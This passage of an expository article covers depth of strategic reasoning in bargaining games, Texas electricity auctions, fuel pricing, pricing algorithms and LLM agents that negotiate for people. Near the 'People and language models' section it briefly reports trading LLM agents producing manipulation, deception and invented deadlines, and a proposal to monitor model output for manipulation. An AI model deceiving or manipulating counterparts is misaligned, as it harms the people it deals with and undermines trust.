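1. It checks whether the offers so far look typical of that type. One method counts how often each amount appears. Another simulates many games against that type and runs the simulated and actual offers through gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive offers compress more than varied ones, so they stand out.
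2. It checks whether its total earnings are within the range that this type of sender would bring.
3. If either check fails, it removes the type from the list permanently.

Once the receiver has ruled out every type of sender it considered, it refuses all offers until the end of the game. Game theorists call this a *grim trigger*. Both agents lose whatever they could still have earned, so a sender that knows about the policy has a reason to avoid triggering it. The receiver can make this threat without understanding how the sender is deceiving it.

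The level-2 sender knows exactly how the alarm works. It still poses as random, but to avoid setting off the alarm it now has to vary its offers and let the receiver earn roughly what it would from a random sender. In the paper's main example, the ratio of the sender's income to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent, and the sender eventually repeated itself too often and set off the alarm. At most settings, the sender that wanted at least half of each unit didn't trade at all, because it would have had to offer too much.

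A threat to refuse future offers also weakens as the game nears its end, because in the last round the receiver has no later trade to withhold. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the defence should allow for last-minute betrayal.

The alarm mainly punishes deception, and it can leave the receiver poorer even when it narrows the income gap. Suppose the sender earns 9 units and the receiver 3 without the alarm, and that the alarm ends the game early with 3 and 2. The ratio of their incomes halves, but the receiver loses a third of its income. Against the sender with the lower minimum, some settings did the receiver little harm and others cut its income by more than half.

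### False alarms

The alarm is most wasteful when the sender really is random. A random sender doesn't respond to threats, so breaking off only forfeits offers averaging half a unit per round. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings and found that, under strict ones, the alarm often classified a truly random sender as an impostor.

The algorithm itself shows why. In the main example, it accepts total earnings only between the 30th and 70th percentiles of what a type would bring. A truly random sender therefore fails the earnings check more than half the time in any given round, and one failure is enough to rule it out for good. (One sentence in the paper describes this setting the other way round, with smaller values being stricter.)

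No combination of settings was best against all the senders. The receiver would need to know which sender it faced to pick the best combination, and if it knew that, it wouldn't need the alarm.

False alarms can have other causes. The receiver may have been wrong about how often a self-interested sender makes a particular offer, or the sender may be more generous than any type on the list. The earnings check reacts to unexpectedly high earnings as well as low ones, although a designer could easily change that. Alon and colleagues also suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, so that one odd offer doesn't end the game.

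### Where the safe response costs nothing

The defence works better in a second game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. The row player picks top or bottom while the column player picks left, middle or right, and the column player pays the row player the amount shown for that pair of choices. They play one of two versions of the game for 12 rounds and learn their earnings only at the end. In the cases relevant here, only the row player knows which version they are playing.

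| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Version 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Version 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Version 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose they are playing version 1. A level-0 row player expects the column player to choose at random, so it picks top, which earns 2 on average, compared with 0.67 for bottom. A level-1 column player sees this, infers version 1, and picks middle, so it loses nothing. A level-2 row player opens with bottom instead. The level-1 column player then wrongly infers version 2, picks left, and loses 4.

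A level-3 column player recognizes the bluff and picks the right-hand column, so a row player that chooses the bottom row loses 2. The level-2 row player can't explain the column player's choice, so it attributes that choice to chance and keeps losing.

With the alarm, the row player notices that its opponent fits no known type and switches to top, the honest choice, which has the better worst case because it can never lose money. The column player then does best with middle, and both end up with 0. The row player gives up no guaranteed payoff by playing safe, whereas a receiver in the ultimatum game can protect itself only by giving up income.

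### When the opponent is simpler than expected

Instead of relying on an alarm, an agent could reason more deeply. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* by putting a level-3 receiver into the ultimatum game.

The extra depth helps against a level-2 sender. The level-3 receiver expects the random-looking offers to be a disguise, and deceives the sender in turn by refusing low offers, as if it were a level-1 receiver that won't accept less than 0.35. The sender believes this and may have to offer as much as 0.4. But a level-1 receiver that really had such a minimum could get those offers too, so a fixed minimum is about as useful here as two more levels of reasoning.

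Reasoning more deeply is a small disadvantage against level-0 senders, which act at random. A level-1 receiver recognises such a sender in two rounds, but the level-3 receiver needs about five because it must first rule out a sender that is only pretending to be random.

The level-3 receiver makes a mistake that lowers its payoff when it faces a self-interested level-0 sender, which opens with an offer of zero or close to it. The receiver expects a deceptive sender to open higher, so it rules out deception. The only other explanation it considers is that the sender is random, so it accepts, which is the best reply to a random sender. The self-interested sender raises its offers only after a refusal, and because the receiver never refuses, it never sees the evidence that would correct its belief. A level-1 receiver would have refused a few times and got much more.

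The receiver's wrong belief costs it money in every round of bargaining. A driver at the two-car crossing could also keep a wrong belief indefinitely, but that belief led to the right action.

The level-3 receiver has the knowledge to avoid this. It can simulate a self-interested level-0 sender, and does so whenever it works out what a level-1 receiver would think, but it never considers that its actual opponent might be one. A receiver that followed the cognitive hierarchy model would expect a mixture of all lower levels and could recognise the simpler sender. Alon and colleagues suggest this as a remedy, though it would require more computation. The receiver could also lower its depth of reasoning once its partner appears harmless.

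In tests with much noisier agents, whose choices depended only loosely on what they wanted, the level-3 receiver mistook a random sender for a clumsy level-2 sender with a low minimum. It still overestimated the sender's depth, but it no longer interpreted the randomness as a deliberate trick.

Alon and colleagues propose that reading too much strategy into simple behaviour may contribute to paranoia. In their simulations, an agent that only tries to maximise its earnings can form this kind of mistaken belief and keep it, but the simulations don't show that people form such beliefs in the same way.

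### How much each further step gains

The same research group had earlier found that scepticism reduces what deeper agents can gain. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated a buyer who first walks to an apple or an orange and takes it, with the distance walked counting against the fruit's value. A seller watches, works out which fruit the buyer prefers, and sets prices for a second purchase. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

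Suppose the orange is nine steps away and worth 10 to the buyer, while the apple is one step away and worth nothing. A level-0 buyer walks to the orange and gains 1. A level-1 seller infers that the orange must be worth at least 9 and charges about that much, so the buyer gains only 1 more. A level-2 buyer takes the apple first and loses 1. The seller learns little from such a short walk and would charge about 5 for each fruit, so the buyer gains 5 on the orange. Taking the apple first raises the buyer's total from 2 to 4.

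A level-3 seller knows about this trick, so it infers nothing from a short walk. This keeps it from being misled, but it still can't recover the information the buyer is hiding. A level-4 buyer therefore has few new ways to deceive the seller and behaves much like a level-2 buyer, with small differences when the two fruits are about equally far away. Each extra level also multiplies the computation by the number of types the agent has to consider.

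De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, measured the gain from each additional order of theory of mind (ToM) in four competitive games: rock–paper–scissors, two five-option versions of it, and a bidding game with numbered tokens. Unlike a level-0 agent, their ToM-0 agent predicts its opponent's behavior, expecting it to repeat past choices.

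If an agent has mostly played paper, a ToM-0 opponent plays scissors. A ToM-1 agent foresees this and plays rock, and a ToM-2 opponent foresees that and plays paper. The agents can also reason at any lower order, and they trust each order according to how well it has predicted the other's moves so far.

| Deeper agent | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ToM-1 | ToM-0 | Clear advantage |
| ToM-2 | ToM-1 | Clear advantage, usually somewhat smaller |
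| ToM-3 | ToM-2 | Marginal advantage |
| ToM-4 | ToM-3 | Almost none |

In the three rock–paper–scissors games, whether a ToM-4 agent beat a ToM-3 agent depended mostly on which learned faster. The number of options didn't explain the pattern, because a ToM-3 agent's advantage remained small with five options. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) also found diminishing returns beyond the second order in a trading game.

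De Weerd and colleagues trace the limit to the shallower player. When a ToM-2 agent meets a ToM-3 agent, the ToM-2 agent's predictions all eventually fail, so it loses confidence in them and goes back to playing like a ToM-0 agent. The ToM-3 agent adjusts, the ToM-2 agent's predictions start working again, and its strategy changes once more. These repeated changes partly protect the ToM-2 agent by making it hard to predict.

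The deceived receiver in the ultimatum game has no such protection. It believes the sender makes offers at random, so it makes no definite prediction about the next offer. It therefore never treats a low offer as a failed prediction and never changes its strategy. This suggests that a shallow agent's losses depend as much on how readily it abandons a failing explanation as on how many steps of reasoning it is behind.

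Random play also limits a deeper reasoner's advantage, because in all four of these games an agent that chooses at random breaks even on average, whatever its opponent does. In rock–paper–scissors, agents seemed to gain more from remembering more past moves than from modelling the opponent. Theory of mind was more useful in the bidding game, where each token can be played only once.

### People and language models

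All these results come from simulated agents whose designers fixed how they reason. Experiments with people show some of the same behaviour but give less evidence about its cause.

In the laboratory market studied in *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025), sellers understood and used misleading presentation while buyers seemed naive, even though both came from the same pool of participants. The study compares this with markets where sellers may stay silent about a product's quality. Buyers in those markets should treat silence as a bad sign but often don't, and sellers profit by disclosing only good news.

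This resembles level-2 sellers facing level-1 buyers. But the buyers would presumably have behaved as the sellers did if they had been given that role, so the difference can't be one of fixed ability. The seller's role itself may prompt the extra step of reasoning, because a seller has to think about buyers to choose a presentation, while a buyer can decide by looking only at the offer.

Alon and colleagues cite work by Lauren Oey and others in which only a model with recursive reasoning could explain several features of how people design lies. Oey's group has also suggested that what people stand to gain or lose guides their detection of lies, which would be somewhat like the alarm's check on earnings. However, *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites research showing that people generally detect deception poorly, and a theory that they assume others are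 telling the truth. Most of that research presumably concerns spoken lies, which may be easier or harder to recognise than misleading offers.

In their work on paranoia, Alon and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which people play the ultimatum game against programmed senders that reason at different depths. They expect most people to adapt to the sender, and people with strong paranoid tendencies to reason too deeply about the simple ones. The experiment could also show whether people break off when an opponent's behaviour doesn't fit anything they know, and how often they do so by mistake.

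For language models, choosing how deeply to reason may be a separate problem from reasoning at that depth. Wagner, Alon and colleagues argue in *Mind Your Theory* (2024) that an agent must first decide whether to use theory of mind and how deeply. A test that tells the model its opponent's level doesn't measure this decision. When Zhang and Sarkar let models choose their own depth, the models reasoned several levels too deep against level-0 opponents, an error in the same direction as the level-3 receiver's.

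Deceptive messages are weaker evidence of deep reasoning. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) sorts messages between trading agents into categories such as manipulation and deception. But a model can produce a false claim or an invented deadline by imitating human sales talk, without predicting what the other agent will believe.

Alon and colleagues suggest that a version of their alarm could monitor a language model's output for attempts to manipulate users. This would require specifying what normal output looks like in each context, which is much harder than specifying the behaviour of three senders with eleven possible offers. False alarms were already a problem in that simpler setting.

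## Electricity auctions and fuel prices set by firms of unequal sophistication

In the bargaining simulations, the researchers knew each agent's depth of reasoning because they had set it. With real firms, researchers usually see only prices, and a high price can have more than one cause. A power company that asks $40 for a megawatt-hour of electricity may spend $39 to generate it, or may spend $30 and expect its rivals to leave room for a large markup. Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) could tell these cases apart in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* because they had data on both costs and bids for companies in Texas.

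A power plant's running cost depends mainly on its fuel efficiency and the price of fuel, and both figures are available. The researchers added the costs of maintenance and pollution permits. Because the figures are available, the companies also know each other's costs, and some even buy data from sensors that measure rival plants' output. They don't know what each rival has promised to deliver under private contracts, or how it decides what to bid.

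### The best bid in the balancing auction

Texas opened its wholesale electricity market in August 2001. Companies sell most of their power by contract and tell the grid operator a day ahead how much they will produce in each hour. Actual demand always differs a little from the plan, so the operator holds an auction for every hour to make up the difference. Companies bid to produce more if an afternoon turns out hotter than expected, and less if it is cooler. About 2 to 5 percent of all power passes through this *balancing auction*.

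Each company submits a schedule of how much power it would add or cut at each price. The operator finds the one price at which the offers add up to the amount needed, and every company trades at that price, whatever it bid.

A company's best schedule depends on its *contract position*, the power it has promised beyond what it planned to produce. Until it has covered that amount it is a buyer and wants a low price, and beyond it the company is a seller and wants a high one. If c is the contract position, m the cost of producing one more unit, and s the number of megawatts that rivals add when the price rises by a dollar, the best quantity to offer at price p is

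$$q = c + s\,(p - m)$$

Suppose a company has no contracts left to cover and a plant that costs $30 to run. If its rivals add 80 megawatts for every dollar the price rises, it should offer 400 megawatts at a price of $35. If it wrongly believes that they add only 20, it will offer 100, because it expects a larger offer to push the price down sharply. In fact, its rivals would cut their own output and limit the fall.

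Many of the Texas companies erred in this direction. One small company had nearly 400 megawatts available in plants that were already running, and offered 35 of those megawatts at high prices. One large company bid almost exactly as the formula prescribes.

### From bids to levels

Hortaçsu and colleagues fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to these differences. Their level-0 company offers exactly the amount it has contracted to supply, whatever the price. A level-1 company assumes its rivals are level-0, so it expects them to respond little to a higher price, and it offers some power but too little. A level-2 company expects some of its rivals to offer power, so it offers more.

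Each further level brings the bid closer to the best one, whereas the pattern alternated at the two-car crossing. The differences between levels soon become small, and in the study's examples, level-4 and level-5 bids are very similar.

The researchers applied the model to twelve companies with 66 percent of the state's generating capacity and took the other companies' bids as given. They used 99 auctions for the hour from 6 pm on weekdays between August 2002 and January 2003, leaving out hours when power lines were congested. For every company and auction, they calculated the bid at each level up to 20. They then looked for the link between size and average depth that brought the predicted bids closest to the real ones:

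$$t = e^{-0.726 \,+\, 14.594 \times \text{size}}$$

Here t is the mean of the Poisson distribution from which a company's level comes, and size is the amount the company would sell on average if it bid optimally. The smallest company, at 11 percent of the size of the largest, had about a 50 percent chance of being level-0, 35 percent of being level-1 and 10 percent of being level-2.

For the largest company, the same formula implies an average of very roughly ten steps of reasoning. The formula gives a high estimate to any company that bids nearly optimally, so a company can get one without anyone reasoning through ten steps.

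Staff seem to matter as well as size. The researchers searched LinkedIn and other public sources for the people who probably ran each company's bidding, and found someone with a degree in economics, business or finance at seven of the twelve companies. Adding this to the model lowered the coefficient on size from 14.6 to 3.1 and gave the best fit of the seven versions they tried. Such a degree multiplies the estimated average depth of reasoning by about 280, which is suspiciously large. With only twelve companies, the variable may simply be separating good bidders from bad ones. These data can't really separate the effect of size from the effect of hiring trained traders, although the article describes size as the strongest influence.

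Experience seems to have helped little. The estimated depth of reasoning rose over the six months, but too little to affect the results, and companies offered no more of their capacity in the market's second year than in its first. However, *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, a 2005 paper on the same market by Hortaçsu and Steven Puller, reported that smaller companies moved closer to the best bids over time.

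### Who pays for a bid that is too high

A company that prices itself out of the auction loses profit, but most of the money that changes hands belongs to others. Suppose the operator needs 300 megawatt-hours. Company A can supply 100 at a cost of $25 each, B 200 at $30, and C 100 at $40. For simplicity, each company that takes part bids its cost.

| | A takes part | A stays out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
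| Price | $30 | $40 | +$10 |
| Buyers pay | $9,000 | $12,000 | +$3,000 |
| A's profit | $500 | $0 | −$500 |
| B's profit | $0 | $2,000 | +$2,000 |
| Cost of production | $8,500 | $10,000 | +$1,500 |

The $2,000 that B gains is a transfer from buyers. The $1,500 is waste, because C burned expensive fuel while A's cheaper plant had power to spare. B gains without deceiving anyone or even noticing A's absence. If B did notice, it could raise its bid and gain more, which would be exploitation, mainly of the buyers.

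Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated the waste by simulating the auctions with some companies reasoning more deeply when they bid. They also simulated mergers in which the larger company's traders take over the bidding for both, while plants and contracts stay the same. The table shows how production costs change in each simulation.

| Simulated change | When the grid needs more power | When it needs less |
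|---|---|---|
| Six smallest companies reach the median company's depth | −7.0% | −18.4% |
| Three smallest reach the median company's depth | −4.7% | −14.2% |
| Companies above the median reach the largest one's depth | −2.7% | −13.4% |
| Smallest and largest merge | −2.6% | −6.5% |
| Median and largest merge | +10.3% | +10.4% |
| Two largest merge | +18.4% | +48.7% |

(The article's introduction gives 9 to 16 percent for raising shallow companies to the median, which doesn't match its table.) These savings apply only to the balancing auction, so the effect on the cost of all Texan electricity would be much smaller.

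When the grid needs more power, the three smallest companies account for about two-thirds of the saving from making all six more sophisticated. They have little capacity, but they withhold most of it. Nearly all the saving comes from changes in their own bids. Costs fall by 7.0 percent if their rivals respond to the improvement, and by 6.2 percent if the rivals don't notice it and bid as before.

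A merger has two opposite effects. Better bidders take over the small company's plants, but fewer competitors remain, so the merged company can profitably ask for higher prices. The first effect is larger only when the other company is also small. Hiring a consultant to write the small company's bids would improve them without removing a competitor.

Deeper reasoning reduces waste here because a company that expects its rivals to offer more also offers more itself. Some waste remains because even the best bid includes a markup. The 2005 paper attributes part of the inefficiency to large companies that used their market power almost optimally.

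The Texas companies erred by expecting too little of their rivals. *When overthinking strategy can cost you* (Moist, 2026) describes economist Nathan Yang's model of the opposite error, in which a firm expects too much. The firm may open a branch or build capacity to deter a rival that was never going to attack. In the model, the long-run cost of this mistake can be more than ten times what the firm would lose to a competitor taking its customers. The first step or two of overestimation causes most of the damage. Yang suggests that some large retailers now closing shops may have overspent in this way, but the model is theoretical and he has not tested that.

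### Could the bids have another cause?

High bids for small quantities could have causes unrelated to beliefs about rivals, and Hortaçsu and colleagues considered many of them. The most obvious is the cost of changing a plant's output at short notice, but industry officials told the researchers that this cost was negligible because the companies had equipment that adjusts production automatically.

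The bids are also evidence against a hidden cost of raising output. One medium-sized company offered quantities below its contract position at about $35, when its cost was $43 and the best bid was about $40. A hidden cost would have led it to ask for more than the best bid, not less. Small companies didn't have slower plants either. If anything, the larger ones could change their output slightly less quickly for their size.

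Risk aversion about the auction does not explain why a company would offer little power. A schedule names a separate quantity for each possible price, so the company can choose the best quantity for every outcome. Its attitude to risk then cancels out of the condition for the best bid, and a cautious company should submit the same schedule as a bold one. This argument covers only the risks in the auction. A manager might still offer little for fear of being blamed if a plant breaks down after the company has promised extra power.

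Collusion is also unlikely. Many small companies sold nothing beyond their contracts, so the large ones would have had to pay them secretly to stay away. Noisy choice was hard to distinguish from shallow reasoning in the market entry experiment, but it is a weaker explanation here. It predicts that companies make profitable bids more often than unprofitable ones, but the small companies repeatedly chose unprofitable bids.

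Inattention is much harder to rule out. The researchers argue that attention would have paid for itself. The best bids would have earned between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than ignoring the auction, depending on the company, which seems enough to pay for a trading desk. But they extrapolated these figures from weekday evenings to every hour of the year, and other hours may be less profitable.

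The strongest evidence for inattention is that the companies could easily have done better. The grid operator published the combined bids two days after each auction. Every company except the largest would have earned more than it did by calculating its best reply to the bids from three days earlier, which required no theory about how rivals think. A level-1 trader who followed the published figures would soon have discovered that rivals offered more than expected.

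Interviews with some of the companies in 2004 support this reading. The larger ones had big trading floors, several employees with doctorates and their own software for calculating bids. The smaller ones had a few people who mostly knew about running plants and had little time for the auction. Hortaçsu and colleagues compare two companies in their lecture slides. One had 13 generating units, and its trader had spent four years trading energy before becoming director of trading. The other, a municipal utility, had two units and a trader with two years on a trading desk and 22 in system operations.

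These bidders are organisations, so a level reflects their budgets, job descriptions and software, not only anyone's reasoning. The researchers accept this and call their model an "as-if" description. It may be misleading to speak of a depth mismatch for a company that is probably level-0, because it has no belief about its rivals that could be wrong. Asking traders to forecast their rivals' offers would help distinguish misjudgment from inattention, because a level-1 trader would give a forecast that is too low, while an inattentive one would have none.

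A nuclear plant's two-month shutdown in the autumn of 2002 provided a partial test by removing about 2,300 megawatts from the market. Rivals then had less cheap power to offer when prices rose, so every company's best schedule added fewer megawatts for each extra dollar in price. The three largest companies went from offering about 73 more megawatts per extra dollar to about 26 during the shutdown. The drop was 19 megawatts after allowing for changes in their own costs and for lasting differences between companies. The three smallest offered about 1.3 more megawatts per extra dollar both before and during the shutdown.

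The small companies evidently did not react to what had happened to their competitors. They were already offering little, but they did respond to changes in their own costs, and a cut in the same proportion as the large companies' would have been big enough to show up in the data. Level-0 predicts this lack of reaction, but it would also occur if nobody at the small companies was following the news about competitors.

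### Does the hierarchy add anything?

The model explains 67 percent of the variation in profits, compared with 49 percent for a model in which every company gives the best reply to its rivals' actual bids. The researchers also estimated the model without data from the shutdown and used it to predict profits during that period. It explained 56 percent of the variation, compared with 25 percent for the best-reply model.

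Predicting new data is a better test than fitting old data, especially since the researchers chose their level-0 rule partly because it resembled the least profitable bids they saw. They also considered a level-0 company that bids at cost, but then companies that reason more deeply would bid more steeply than those that reason less deeply, which is the opposite of the pattern in the data. This rules out one alternative within the theory, but not a rule without a hierarchy, such as "the smaller the company, the less of its spare capacity it offers", which might predict profits just as well.

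Ariel Pakes (2017), commenting on a draft of *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, noted that the study had to make detailed assumptions that nobody had tested empirically, though he thought research on the problem had to start somewhere. A laboratory experiment, *Going... going... wrong* (Rasooly, 2021), gives more reason for caution. It used two kinds of auction in which the level-k model and equilibrium make clearly different predictions: an all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids, and a sealed-bid auction in which bids might be cancelled.

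In Rasooly's experiment, people bid much more than a level-k model with plausible levels predicted, and equilibrium predicted their bids clearly better. When Rasooly fitted levels to the bids anyway, the levels were implausibly high and unrelated to the same people's levels in a game known to prompt level-k reasoning. The result doesn't refute the Texas study, because these people were bidding for a prize in a laboratory, while the Texan companies were selling power every hour. But it does show that fitting a level-k model to auction bids can assign a level to a bidder who didn't reason in levels.

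### Petrol stations that expect a reply

Measuring depth of reasoning outside the market avoids some of this difficulty. In *Minds, Models and Markets* (2026), Han, Huffman and Liu studied petrol station managers. According to Gill and Rosokha, the managers played a variant of the 11–20 game, used to estimate each manager's level of reasoning, and answered survey questions without being paid for accurate answers. Managers with high cognitive skill charged higher prices. Han and colleagues explain this with a model in which level-2 managers expect rivals to respond to a price cut and level-1 managers don't.

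Suppose two fuel stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a profit of 10 cents a litre. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and the other does nothing, the first might sell 1,500 litres and earn $120 instead of $100. If the other matches the cut, each still sells 1,000 litres but earns only $80. A level-1 manager expects no response and cuts the price, while a level-2 manager expects the rival to match and keeps the price where it is. When two level-2 managers face each other, the high price can last as a convention.

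Deeper reasoning has opposite effects in the two markets. A Texan company that reasons further expects more competition and offers more power, while a station manager who reasons further expects retaliation and competes less. The higher petrol price is mostly a transfer from drivers to stations. It causes waste only when drivers give up journeys worth more than the fuel cost.

The evidence on how managers reason is weaker than the evidence on prices. Skilled managers may also charge more because they judge demand better. Georganas and colleagues found that a person's level of reasoning often fails to carry over from one game to another, and a single round of the 11–20 game is very different from a price war that lasts for months. The method Gill and Rosokha used for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would be a better measure.

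Similar patterns in fuel prices can arise without differences in how deeply firms reason. *A Dynamic Game Model to Estimate Market Competitiveness* (2026) examined monthly diesel prices in 31 Chinese provinces from 2013 to 2017. The two dominant companies, PetroChina and Sinopec, charged nearly the same average price, 7,037 and 7,029 yuan per tonne. Each may have expected the other to follow its moves, but the closeness could also have come from a shared government price ceiling or from reluctance to change prices in case this annoyed customers and officials. After allowing for that reluctance, the study still found behaviour close to collusion, though that estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

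In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (2023), Byrne, de Roos and colleagues studied a petrol market in which one company lost its detailed, frequent data on rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement. Competition then weakened and margins rose. Byrne and colleagues argue that a company that can't follow its rivals closely is in effect committed to its own price. An outsider might mistake the company's slow responses for shallow reasoning, though its managers may have reasoned as deeply as before.

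### Traders and software

The large Texan companies were already using software to calculate their bids in 2002, which was part of what set them apart from the small ones. The data end in January 2003, so they don't cover the effects of later automation. A bidding program could make up for the shortage of staff and time that seems to have held the small companies back, and the simulations suggest that this would lower production costs.

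The program would still need an assumption about its rivals. The rule of responding to the bids from three days earlier did well in calculations where one company at a time adopted it. If every company used the rule, the old bids would no longer be a reliable guide to the new ones, because all the companies would be changing their bids in response to them.

Simulations also suggest that more sophisticated programs don't always benefit buyers. Methenitis, Kaisers and La Poutré modelled software agents that compete on price in retail markets and reason about each other in levels. Agents with bounded rationality produced smoother price movements and lower costs for buyers. The researchers conclude that designers should consider a program's effect on the whole market as well as its owner's profit. Some newer pricing agents start without any view of their rivals. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*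 (2026), two of four language models always opened at the same fixed price, which was higher than a monopolist would charge.

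## Pricing programs and AI agents that bargain for people

In April 2011, a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, was on sale at Amazon for $23,698,655.93. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen followed the listing for about a week and worked out the cause, which he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, and both seem to have let a program set the price. Once a day, profnath's program changed its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspects that bordeebook charged more because it had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if anyone ordered one.

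Each full cycle multiplied both prices by the product of the two factors:

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.2684$$

That is a rise of about 27 percent. Eisen doesn't report the starting price, but at this rate $100 would become $23.7 million in about 52 cycles, or a little over seven weeks. The rate closely fits the prices in the original account, since eight more cycles would bring the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw on the second day to within $50 of the peak.

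Each rule treated the other seller's price as fixed and didn't allow for the other program's response. Pricing a book 0.17 percent below a rival's or 27 percent above it makes sense if the rival's price doesn't change. We could call both sellers level-1, each facing a level-0 rival that never changes its price, or level-0, because they made no predictions. The mistake was so visible only because the two factors multiply to more than 1. If both programs had used 0.9983, prices would have fallen by about 0.3 percent per cycle.

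On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Eisen remarks that neither program had a sanity check. From a starting price of $100, a ceiling of $500 would have stopped the climb within about a week.

### Raising prices by reacting faster

Prices can also rise when a firm does anticipate its rival's reaction. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked hourly prices for allergy drugs at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them only early on Sundays. The fastest retailers reacted quickly when slower ones changed a price. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30 percent more.

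A retailer that sets its prices weekly gains few customers by cutting them on Sunday, because competitors' programs, which update prices hourly, soon cut theirs too. If the retailer expects this, it has less reason to cut. A faster competitor can then charge slightly less than the weekly retailer and still charge more than it could in ordinary competition.

Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells

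$$84 - 3 \times \text{own price} + 2 \times \text{rival's price}$$

units a week. The table shows what happens under different ways of setting prices.

| How the firms set prices | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the same time | $21 | $21 | $1,323 | $1,323 |
| Slow firm first, fast firm gives its best reply | $24 | $22 | $1,344 | $1,452 |
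| Fast firm commits to a threat (explained below) | $40 | $33 | $1,200 | $2,145 |
| As a cartel | $42 | $42 | $1,764 | $1,764 |

In the second row, if the slow firm assumed its rival would keep charging $22, it would expect a cut from $24 to $21 to raise its profit to $1,365. But the fast firm would respond by cutting its price to $21, leaving the slow firm with $1,323. The higher prices therefore depend on the slow firm thinking one step further, like the petrol station managers who expect rivals to match a price cut. The fast firm only needs a formula for the best reply to the price it sees.

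Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent across the five retailers. They got these figures by fitting a model to the data, not by comparing prices before and after a retailer sped up. The slower retailers may also have charged more for other reasons, such as having customers who compare prices less. Brown and MacKay also cite Assad and colleagues' (2020) study of petrol stations, which found higher prices only when both stations in a two-station market had adopted better pricing technology. Unequal speed can't explain that result, though collusion or commitment by both stations could.

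The slow firm in the second row still has to look ahead, but *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows that a fast firm can raise prices even when its rival considers only its immediate profit. In the example, the fast firm's program could charge $33 as long as the slow firm charges $40, and $10 otherwise. The slow firm earns $1,200 by charging $40 and at most about $901 at any other price, so it charges $40. The fast firm then earns more than its share of a cartel's profit, while the slow firm earns less than it would in ordinary competition.

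The fast firm can exploit the slow one even if neither misjudges how deeply the other reasons. The shallow receiver in the ultimatum game lost money because of a false belief, whereas the slow firm responds correctly to a real threat. The threat works because the fast firm has committed to its rule, even though carrying it out would be expensive. In Brown and MacKay's simulations, rivals that learned by a simple rule soon ended up in the same position as the slow firm, and buyers can be worse off than under a cartel.

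Competition law has trouble with such cases because the firms have made no agreement. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that a single firm with a better algorithm can start the harm in an otherwise competitive market. They propose regulating when and how firms set prices. In the example, if both firms had to set their prices at the same time once a week, the price would return to $21.

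### Stronger and weaker agents at the bargaining table

AI agents built on language models can also haggle in ordinary language for their owners, some of whom may have better agents than others. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models negotiate over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, and the buyer also knew its budget while the seller knew the wholesale cost. The study treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared it with GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models, using 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

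Weak buyers paid the strong seller 1 to 2 percent more than the strong buyer did. Weak sellers got 7 to 14 percent less from the strong buyer than the strong seller did. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, but the percentages refer to the price paid, so profit must have fallen by a larger percentage. If a seller pays $80 for a product and its price falls from $94 to $81, the price drops by 14 percent and the profit by 93 percent. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so these results mostly reflect house sales.

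In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their real belongings in the company's Slack channels in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. Two used Claude Opus 4.5 for everyone, and the other two gave each person an equal chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and participants didn't find out which until they had completed a survey.

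For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was only $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The company cautions that the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance could easily produce that split, but the group is too small to rule out that some people noticed a difference. The negotiations run by Zhu and colleagues had no real owners, so they can't show whether people would notice.

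A more capable model doesn't always get the larger share. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a supplier had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. Pairs of the most capable models earned 98.9 percent of the possible joint profit, compared with 91.0 percent for pairs from the weakest group.

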